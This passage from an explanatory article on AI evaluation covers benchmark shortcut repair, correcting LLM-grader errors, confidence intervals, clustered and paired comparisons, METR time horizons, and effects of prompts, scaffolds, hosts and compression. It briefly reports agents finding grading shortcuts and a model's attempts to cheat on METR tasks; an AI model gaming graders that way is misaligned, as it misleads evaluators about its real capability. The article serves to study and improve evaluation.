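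Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original shortcuts stopped working, but the tool found new ones when it searched again, and only four benchmarks had improved by more than half. Those four already had good isolation and predictable scoring. After three rounds of attack and repair, shortcuts worked on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none of the tasks in OSWorld or WebArena. Patches did little for benchmarks where the agent and grader run in the same process, and the researchers conclude that the design of those benchmarks has to change.

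A result of zero means only that this tool found nothing more. The same coding assistant, Claude Code, powered both the attacks and the repairs, so it could have missed the same weakness in both roles. Repairs can also make a grader too strict, so it is worth rerunning the reference and alternative solutions afterwards.

### When a language model does the grading

Some answers vary too much to grade with exact matching or software tests. Evaluators often give these to a language model, which compares each response with the answer key and passes or fails it. Such a grader will make some errors even after repairs, but an evaluator can measure them and correct the score.

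Evaluators can test a grader on a sample of responses that people have labelled as correct or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of correct responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong responses that it fails. A grader that passes 95 of 100 correct responses and fails 80 of 100 wrong ones has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80.

The observed score then has two parts, the correct responses that the grader passes and the wrong ones that it passes by mistake:

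observed score = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

This is the same arithmetic as for broken tasks, with the grader's errors in place of the tasks' faults. Solving for the true accuracy gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language models:

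true accuracy = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the grader above, an observed score of 0.70 corrects to 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67, and an observed score of 0.30 corrects to 0.10 / 0.75, or 0.13. The correction is larger for the weaker model because most of its responses are wrong, and the grader passes one in five wrong responses. A model that got everything wrong would still score 20%. The two kinds of grading error cancel out at a true accuracy of 80%, and above that the grader understates accuracy.

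The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the sensitivity and specificity are only estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this. If A is the corrected accuracy, p the observed score, n the number of responses graded, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and wrong responses that people labelled, then:

standard error² = [p(1 − p)/n + A² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − A)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

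Suppose the grader marks 1,000 responses from each of the two models. If its error rates were known exactly, both corrected scores would have a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If the error rates are estimated from 100 labelled responses of each kind, the standard error is 3.3 points for the stronger model and 5.0 for the weaker one. The weaker model's true accuracy could then plausibly be between about 3% and 23%. Having the grader mark unlimited extra responses would only reduce the weaker model's standard error to 4.6 points.

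Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty about the weaker model comes from the specificity, so the evaluator should ask people to label a larger number of wrong responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small number of each kind first, for example ten, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

### When the grader's error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every model, even if the models differ in accuracy, as long as the grader's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. This condition can fail, because one model may write more convincing wrong answers than another.

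Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, but the grader's specificity is 0.80 on the first and 0.60 on the second. If its sensitivity is 0.95 on both, their observed scores are 65% and 73%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the first model, they become 60% and 71%. The correction divides the false gap by 0.75, which widens it from 8 points to 11. With a worse grader, the divisor is smaller and the gap widens further.

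Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in grader quality between responses from two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology, the harder of his two subjects, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, low enough that its verdicts there may have been worthless. A stronger grader, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 on Qwen's and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. When Fiedler used the same correction for both models on biology, a comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

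Error rates can also rise with difficulty, as happened on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician went through every problem twice to produce a cleaner version, Omni-MATH-2. The mathematician edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that didn't suit a grader comparing final answers, for example because they asked for a proof or were missing a diagram.

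Ballon and colleagues then had two graders mark five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems: Omni-Judge, a small model that the original benchmark's creators had trained for the job, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and put Google's Gemini 3 Pro first. On the easiest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest quarter, it scored Gemini 12.0 points lower but another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, 3.9 points higher, so no single correction to its scores could fix both differences.

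Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed, to find out which grader was right. They found dataset errors in 14 of them. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. Yet GPT-5's total score was almost the same with either grader, because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Similar totals are therefore poor evidence that two graders agree on individual answers.

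The 96.4% covers only the roughly 8% of GPT-5's answers on which the graders disagreed, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. An audit of disagreements also can't find mistakes that both graders make, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is nearly always right. Ballon and colleagues found some of these shared mistakes among the problems they had set aside. For 28 problems with missing diagrams, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong.

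A faulty answer key can also mislead a capable grader. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2, which work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but the grader, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it had been told to trust the key.

### Newer ways to use an imperfect grader

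Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to the shared correction that uses human labels for a sample of the tested model's answers. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy on that sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the grader's pass rates on the full set and on the sample. This method doesn't assume that the grader makes the same errors on every model. It was more reliable than the shared correction in Fiedler's simulations, but it costs more because each model needs its own labels.

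Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, instead decide whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Their method uses a small labelled sample to estimate the failure rate the grader would report for a model exactly at the limit, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. For example, if the limit is 25%, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 would report a failure rate of about 24% for a model at the limit. With 100 labelled responses, the evaluator should approve a model only if the reported rate is below about 19%, which keeps the chance of wrongly approving it at roughly 5%.

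The method gains little from adding many machine verdicts. In this example, the 100 labels alone would give an estimated failure rate with a standard error of 4.3 points. Adding 10,000 verdicts from the grader reduces the standard error to 3.7 points, but it would be 0.6 if the grader's error rates were known exactly. Feng and colleagues also found this gap in their experiments, and showed that a sufficiently poor grader makes the test worse than using the human labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small labelled sample with many machine verdicts to estimate a failure rate.

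A grader can also leave the hardest cases to people. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), if a grader's uncertainty about a response is too high, it first searches the web. If its uncertainty is still too high, it passes the response to a person. The researchers use labelled examples to set the level of uncertainty at which this happens so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the grader's own verdicts stays below a chosen limit. The limit applies to the average across those verdicts, so the error rate could still be high for one model or one type of question. The final score also has to include the responses that people marked, or it will leave out many of the difficult ones.

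Known cases can test the whole procedure as well as the grader. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used them to check a test of how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. He first compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. He then trained models on medical advice with increasing shares of harmful advice, which exposed a limit of the test. A model that reasoned before answering showed no shift until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with its reasoning switched off, the shift grew steadily with the share.

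Kaplan argues that a grader's mistakes matter less in before-and-after comparisons, because they cancel out if they stay the same. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, a true change of 10 points would appear as a change of 7.5 points in the same direction. However, retraining a model can change how it writes, which can change the grader's error rates. Evaluators can check for this by having people label some responses from both versions of the model.

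## Estimating statistical uncertainty in a score

A model that scores 70% on GPQA Diamond has answered about 139 of the 198 questions correctly. On another 198 questions of the same kind, it might have answered 130 or 148 correctly, even with a perfect answer key and grader. Evaluators can calculate how large such differences usually are, but the calculation depends on where the tasks came from and how they relate to each other.

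### What the tasks are a sample of

The usual calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool, which Miller calls a super-population and imagines as infinite and unseen. The model's true score is its average result over the whole pool, and its benchmark score estimates that average.

In practice, nobody draws tasks at random from such a pool. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems specifically for the benchmark, and when OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, it kept as many of the longest tasks as it could. The theory can still apply if the pool is defined as the tasks the same people would have produced by repeating the same procedure. But then the error bar applies only to those hypothetical tasks, not to mathematics or programming in general.

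Deliberate selection can also make the formula wrong. If the builders spread their tasks evenly across subjects, two benchmarks built this way will resemble each other more than two random samples would, so the formula overstates the chance error. If they remove every task that a certain model solves, they lower that model's score, and the formula misses this because it covers only chance error.

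For some purposes, people care only about the particular questions in a test, not a larger pool of similar ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of important unsolved problems and a driving theory test with published questions. In these cases, the only chance error in the score comes from the model's own variability.

### The standard error of a percentage

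Suppose that the true score is p and that the grader gives each response a 1 or a 0. On a randomly drawn task, the result is 1 with probability p, which is 1 − p above the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which is p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

variance of one result = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct responses on n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into a score and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

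standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 70% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/198), or 3.3 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the chance error in an average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, so about 95% of errors are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 63.6% to 76.4%. The 95% means that if evaluators drew new questions and calculated a new interval many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

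### What repeated runs add

Let x be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly. It varies between questions because some are harder than others. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of x across questions + average of x(1 − x)

If x is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, the variance of a question's score is the variance of x, which comes from the choice of questions, plus the average of x(1 − x), which comes from the randomness of the responses. Averaging K responses to each question divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged.

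In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. With K responses per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/(6K), which is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with a single response. On a benchmark of 198 questions, this has the following effect.

| Responses per question | Variance compared with one response | Standard error (percentage points) |
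|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 2.1 |

Sampling four responses to each question reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of questions would, and sampling more than ten reduces it little further. An evaluator who ran the model ten times and treated the 1,980 responses as separate questions would report a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure.

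Repeated runs reduce the variance less when a model consistently passes or fails the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results on software tasks, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task with mixed results, repeated runs could remove only a third of the variance, compared with two thirds in Miller's example.

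When a model answers multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, evaluators can remove the randomness of its responses by scoring it on the probability it gives to the correct option. Setting the temperature to zero is a worse way to do this because it can cause bias and turns each x into 0 or 1. In Miller's example, this raises the variance of x from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

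Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores as their margin of error. Wang objects that this ignores the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for computing its confidence intervals this way. The spread of a few totals is also a poor measure of the model's own variability. Five runs give only five totals, but measuring the variation within each question makes use of all five responses to it. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions.

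### Related tasks

The formula for the standard error assumes that each task is an independent draw. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get many of the questions about it wrong. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If a model can't solve a problem in English, it probably can't solve it in Swahili either.

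Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, allow for this. If sᵢ is the result on question i and s̄ is the average score, then:

clustered standard error² = simple standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

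Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The third, RACE-H, is another reading test. The last column shows how many unrelated questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
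|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Grouping among questions doesn't always affect the uncertainty much, as RACE-H shows, so evaluators have to check. Coding benchmarks should be checked more closely than they usually are. All 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects, and a model with good knowledge of one project may do well on all of that project's tasks. The clustered formula would also be unreliable here, because it would have to estimate the variation between projects from only 12 of them.

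### Comparing two models task by task

People mostly use benchmarks to decide which of two models is better. If the models took different sets of tasks, the variances of their scores add up:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When both models attempt the same tasks, this is needlessly pessimistic, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them roughly unchanged. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, with the following results.

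| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 350 | 50 |
| A fails | 30 | 70 |

Model A scores 80% and model B scores 76%. Their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.9 points, which combine to give a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to 9.1 points, so the lead might be luck.

To compare A and B directly, the evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each task. The difference is 1 on 50 tasks, −1 on 30, and 0 on the other 420. Its average is 0.04, and its variance is 80/500 − 0.04², or 0.158. The standard error is √(0.158/500), or 1.8 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. The same data now support the conclusion that A is better on tasks of this kind.

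Wang applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. When each model gives one response per task, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. In the example above, both are 1.8 points. This rule is useful to readers of published results, who often have only the two totals. However, it is an observation about current models and might not hold for an unusual one. Wang suspects that it holds because developers train current models on similar data with similar methods.

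Wang also separated the noise in these comparisons into two parts, one from the difficulty of the tasks and one from the randomness of the responses. Comparing models task by task largely cancels the first part, so the second is typically larger, at least at the temperatures people ordinarily use. Averaging repeated responses therefore helps much more in a task-by-task comparison than it does with a single score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need to be 11 points apart for an ordinary comparison to be significant at the 5% level. Either averaging or task-by-task comparison reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

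A training experiment on SWE-bench Verified had a similar outcome. Two versions of a model started from the same point and then received different training. In a task-by-task comparison, one version led by 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. When Wang averaged each version's results over five successive stages of training, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors.

Rankings of many models need a further correction, because among dozens of comparisons a few will look significant by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, and after correcting for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, which is about 2.2 standard errors and would have been significant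 as a single comparison. But Chandrahas had only the total scores and couldn't compare the models task by task. Individual results might show that some or all of these gaps are significant, which is a good reason for developers to publish them.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. In the example with 500 tasks, if A's true lead were 4 points, a task-by-task comparison would detect it only about 61% of the time. Evaluators can work out beforehand how many tasks they need. To detect a difference of δ in 80% of cases, while wrongly announcing a difference in 5% of cases where there is none, they need:

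n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' chances of success. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of model A's and model B's responses within a task, averaged over tasks, and K is the number of responses per task.

Suppose again that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6. To detect a difference of 3 points, the evaluator needs about 3,630 tasks with one response each, 1,020 with ten, or 730 with an unlimited number.

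Miller's figure for the last case is 969, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Very few agent benchmarks are that big. He gets 969 by setting ω² to 1/9, although his assumed correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. The slip makes little difference to his advice, because real models also vary in their responses.

A small benchmark gives an imprecise score when models solve some of its tasks and fail others, although some people argue that it is good enough if the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Wang accepts that argument for a single famous problem, because a solution would be so surprising that nobody would ask for a larger sample. An agent may work for hours on a task, but the grader records only a pass or a fail. Wang suggests that evaluators with few tasks get more information from each one, much as an interviewer pays attention to how a candidate reaches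 an answer.

### Checking the intervals on simulated data

Simulations with known true scores can show whether 95% intervals contain the true score 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, picked 100 true scores at random between 0 and 1. For each score, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true score.

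The usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time at every benchmark size tested. Even with 100 questions, they contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which measures how much the score varies when questions are repeatedly drawn from the benchmark itself, also contained the true score too rarely.

Two methods produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should, even with very few questions. The first, the Wilson interval, dates from 1927 and includes every possible true score p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed score, where n is the number of questions. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed score instead of p, which makes its intervals unreliable near 0% and 100%. The second method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every true score as equally likely, then uses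 the results to work out which ones remain plausible. Clopper-Pearson intervals also contained the true score often enough, but they were wider than necessary.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because it assumes that all true scores are equally likely, which is how Bowyer and colleagues drew them. Its intervals were therefore bound to be right on average. In other simulations, where the assumption was wrong, the method still generally did at least as well as the usual formula. The Wilson interval doesn't make this assumption, so its good result is more persuasive.

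Bowyer and colleagues found that standard methods, including Miller's clustered standard errors, did badly on small samples when questions were related or when two models were compared task by task. A Bayesian model that accounted for groups of related questions had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's formulas are therefore best used on larger benchmarks. Simulation can also catch programming mistakes. Chandrahas tested the intervals in his software on 200 simulated datasets and checked his other routines against an independent statistics package.

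### One failure among 41 problems

The choice of formula matters a lot for the best models, whose scores are often close to 100%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 with the corrected answer key. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of which are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones. This score fits 40 correct answers out of 41.

For a score of 97.6%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval from about 93% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%. We can check its lower end, which is more precisely 87.4%. If that were the true score, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and the observed score would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors higher.

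When a model solves all 41 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model would never fail. The Wilson interval for the same score runs from 91% to 100%. A model with a true score of 95% has a 12% chance of solving all 41 problems, and whenever it does, the usual interval misses the true score.

All these intervals treat the 41 problems as a sample from the problems the same mathematicians might have written. Anyone who only wants to know how many of the existing problems Astra can solve doesn't need the intervals.

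### Time horizons as estimates from a curve

Some capability measures come from a fitted curve rather than a simple average, which adds further uncertainty. The best-known example is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert takes. The horizon measures difficulty, and models that succeed usually finish much faster than people do.

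METR has each model attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, several times each. It then assumes that the chance of success depends on the human time t in the following way:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of h and β that make the model's successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

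The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The predicted success rate is 82% on one-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 48-hour prediction depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

The human times are estimates too. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful attempts. A researcher estimates the time for the remaining tasks. METR (2026) checked its own method in March and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

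Errors of this size also inflate the horizons of the strongest models, since the tasks at the top of the list are partly there because somebody overestimated them. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that allowing for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. The extrapolation is very uncertain, since adding the same amount of noise again sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

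Before the March analysis, METR corrected its fitting program by removing a penalty on large values of β. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results determine the left part of its curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

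When METR changed the results of Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve makes failures on very easy tasks extremely improbable, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, and it puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. This makes a single figure of 12 hours hard to defend, although 8 hours is well inside METR's published interval.

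METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts, and fits a new curve each time. This accounts for the choice of tasks and the model's variability, but treats the human times and the type of curve as fixed. The journalist Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

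The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks.

Even the larger collection soon had too few long tasks to measure a stronger model precisely. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of those five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

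In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help find an upper limit. Timing people on them also costs more, and if METR has to rely on estimates for most of them, errors in the human times will matter more than before.

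### Errors that no interval includes

All these methods measure how much a score would change with other tasks from the same pool or other responses from the same model. They don't detect faults that affect the whole pool. For the score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, the usual interval is 77.4% to 83.2%, but audits of that benchmark found so many broken tasks that the true accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 100%.

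Leaked tasks cause the same problem, since a bootstrap redraws them along with the rest. A difference between results on public and private tasks can be a sign of leakage. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%. Leakage could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. The drop also came almost entirely from a few tasks about making programs run better, and Opus 4.6 does well at this kind of work elsewhere too. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

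The interval also does not account for the choice of rules for counting a success. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

The hardest error to allow for comes from testing on the wrong tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so that a program can grade them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for clear-cut work, and cites data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that models manage only much shorter tasks in real use. Witkin similarly argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. METR itself reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

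Evaluators can respond by choosing tasks that differ more from one another, even if they can run only a few. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. Five tasks this different are hardly a sample from a single population, so an interval around their average score would mean little. For the November update, METR also had models design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

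## Experiments that change the prompt, software or model version

A benchmark score also depends on the evaluator's choice of prompt, scaffold, temperature and often the company that hosts the model. The usual standard error treats these choices as fixed. Researchers can measure the effect of one choice by rerunning the same model on the same tasks with only that choice changed, then comparing the scores.

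Before testing a change to the prompt, software or model, evaluators need to know how much the score varies when nothing changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single attempt at each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at a temperature of zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. If a new method beats an old one by 2 or 3 points, the difference may be due to chance.

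Rounding is one reason a temperature of zero doesn't make results repeatable. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the same model at that setting on two computers, and the responses diverged after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The computers had added the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the rounded result. Those digits can determine which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

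### Prompts and temperature

Even a simple multiple-choice test has no standard prompt. Epoch AI looked at four programs used to run GPQA Diamond. Their default temperatures range from 0 to 1, and only two of them prompt the model to think step by step.

Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an openly available model from OpenAI, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The differences weren't statistically significant, and Epoch saw variation of this size even without changing the set-up.

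The prompt may still have an effect, since a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the prompts task by task, with many more runs of each, would be more conclusive.

A faulty prompt can make a model look far more sensitive to wording than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested five prompts on MMLU, a general knowledge test. One prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, prompts would have appeared to cause 70% of the variance in the average score.

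On GPQA Diamond, it doesn't seem to matter much who runs the test. Epoch AI compared the scores that seven developers reported with its own results. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none of the gaps was significant. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, so developers may have a small advantage.

### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

Scaffolds have a much larger effect on agents. Epoch reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These seem to be percentage points, which would amount to up to 55 and 75 of the 500 tasks, far more than one would expect from rerunning the same set-up. Scaffolds differ in instructions, sampling settings and tools all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

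Evaluators can test every model in one common scaffold or look for the best scaffold for each, and the two approaches may rank the models differently. Suppose model A solves 60% of the tasks in a simple common scaffold and 72% in one designed for it, while model B solves 64% and 66%. B leads by 4 points in the common scaffold, but A leads by 6 when each model uses the scaffold designed for it.

A common scaffold makes models easier to compare because they all get the same instructions and tools. It suits a company that wants to know which model will work best in software it has already built. But it can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to use different tools.

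Testing each model with its best scaffold gives a score closer to its full capability. This matters more for safety, since someone who wants to misuse a model will not be limited to the evaluator's simple scaffold. But if the evaluator tries twenty scaffolds on the benchmark and reports the highest score, some of the gain will be luck. Choosing the scaffold on tasks outside the benchmark avoids this bias. The search should also be equally thorough for every model, or the ranking will partly reflect the evaluator's effort.

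### Hosting companies and compressed models

Many companies host the same openly available models and sell access to them. Epoch tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging scores over four runs each, and found that every model's score depended on the host. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

Some hosts returned the empty and cut-off answers already mentioned, and some also rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Others advertised a longer maximum response than they allowed. Requests for gpt-oss that reached Amazon's service through an intermediary lost the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. The hosts also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem for independent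 evaluators who want to test new models as soon as they come out.

Epoch normally resolves failed requests before it publishes a score, so its published results should be less affected than this experiment suggests. The lost reasoning setting is harder to notice, because the responses look normal. Evaluators can check a host by first running a test on which the model's score is already known.

Storing a model's numbers less precisely also makes it cheaper to run. Kaplan tested how this affects the responses of a small model from Alibaba, using 220 prompts in five subjects. Another language model rated the responses from 1 to 7, and Kaplan compared each compressed version with the average of two ordinary runs. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 made no detectable difference. At 3 bits, the ratings fell by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics problems,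 so a prose-only check would have underestimated the drop in mathematics by about half.

Some of the problems had known answers. A different shortcut, which skips some of the model's layers, cut the number of mathematics problems the model solved from 19 of 27 to 6. Rerunning the unmodified model also changed some results. Its two runs agreed on success or failure for only 31 of 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks.

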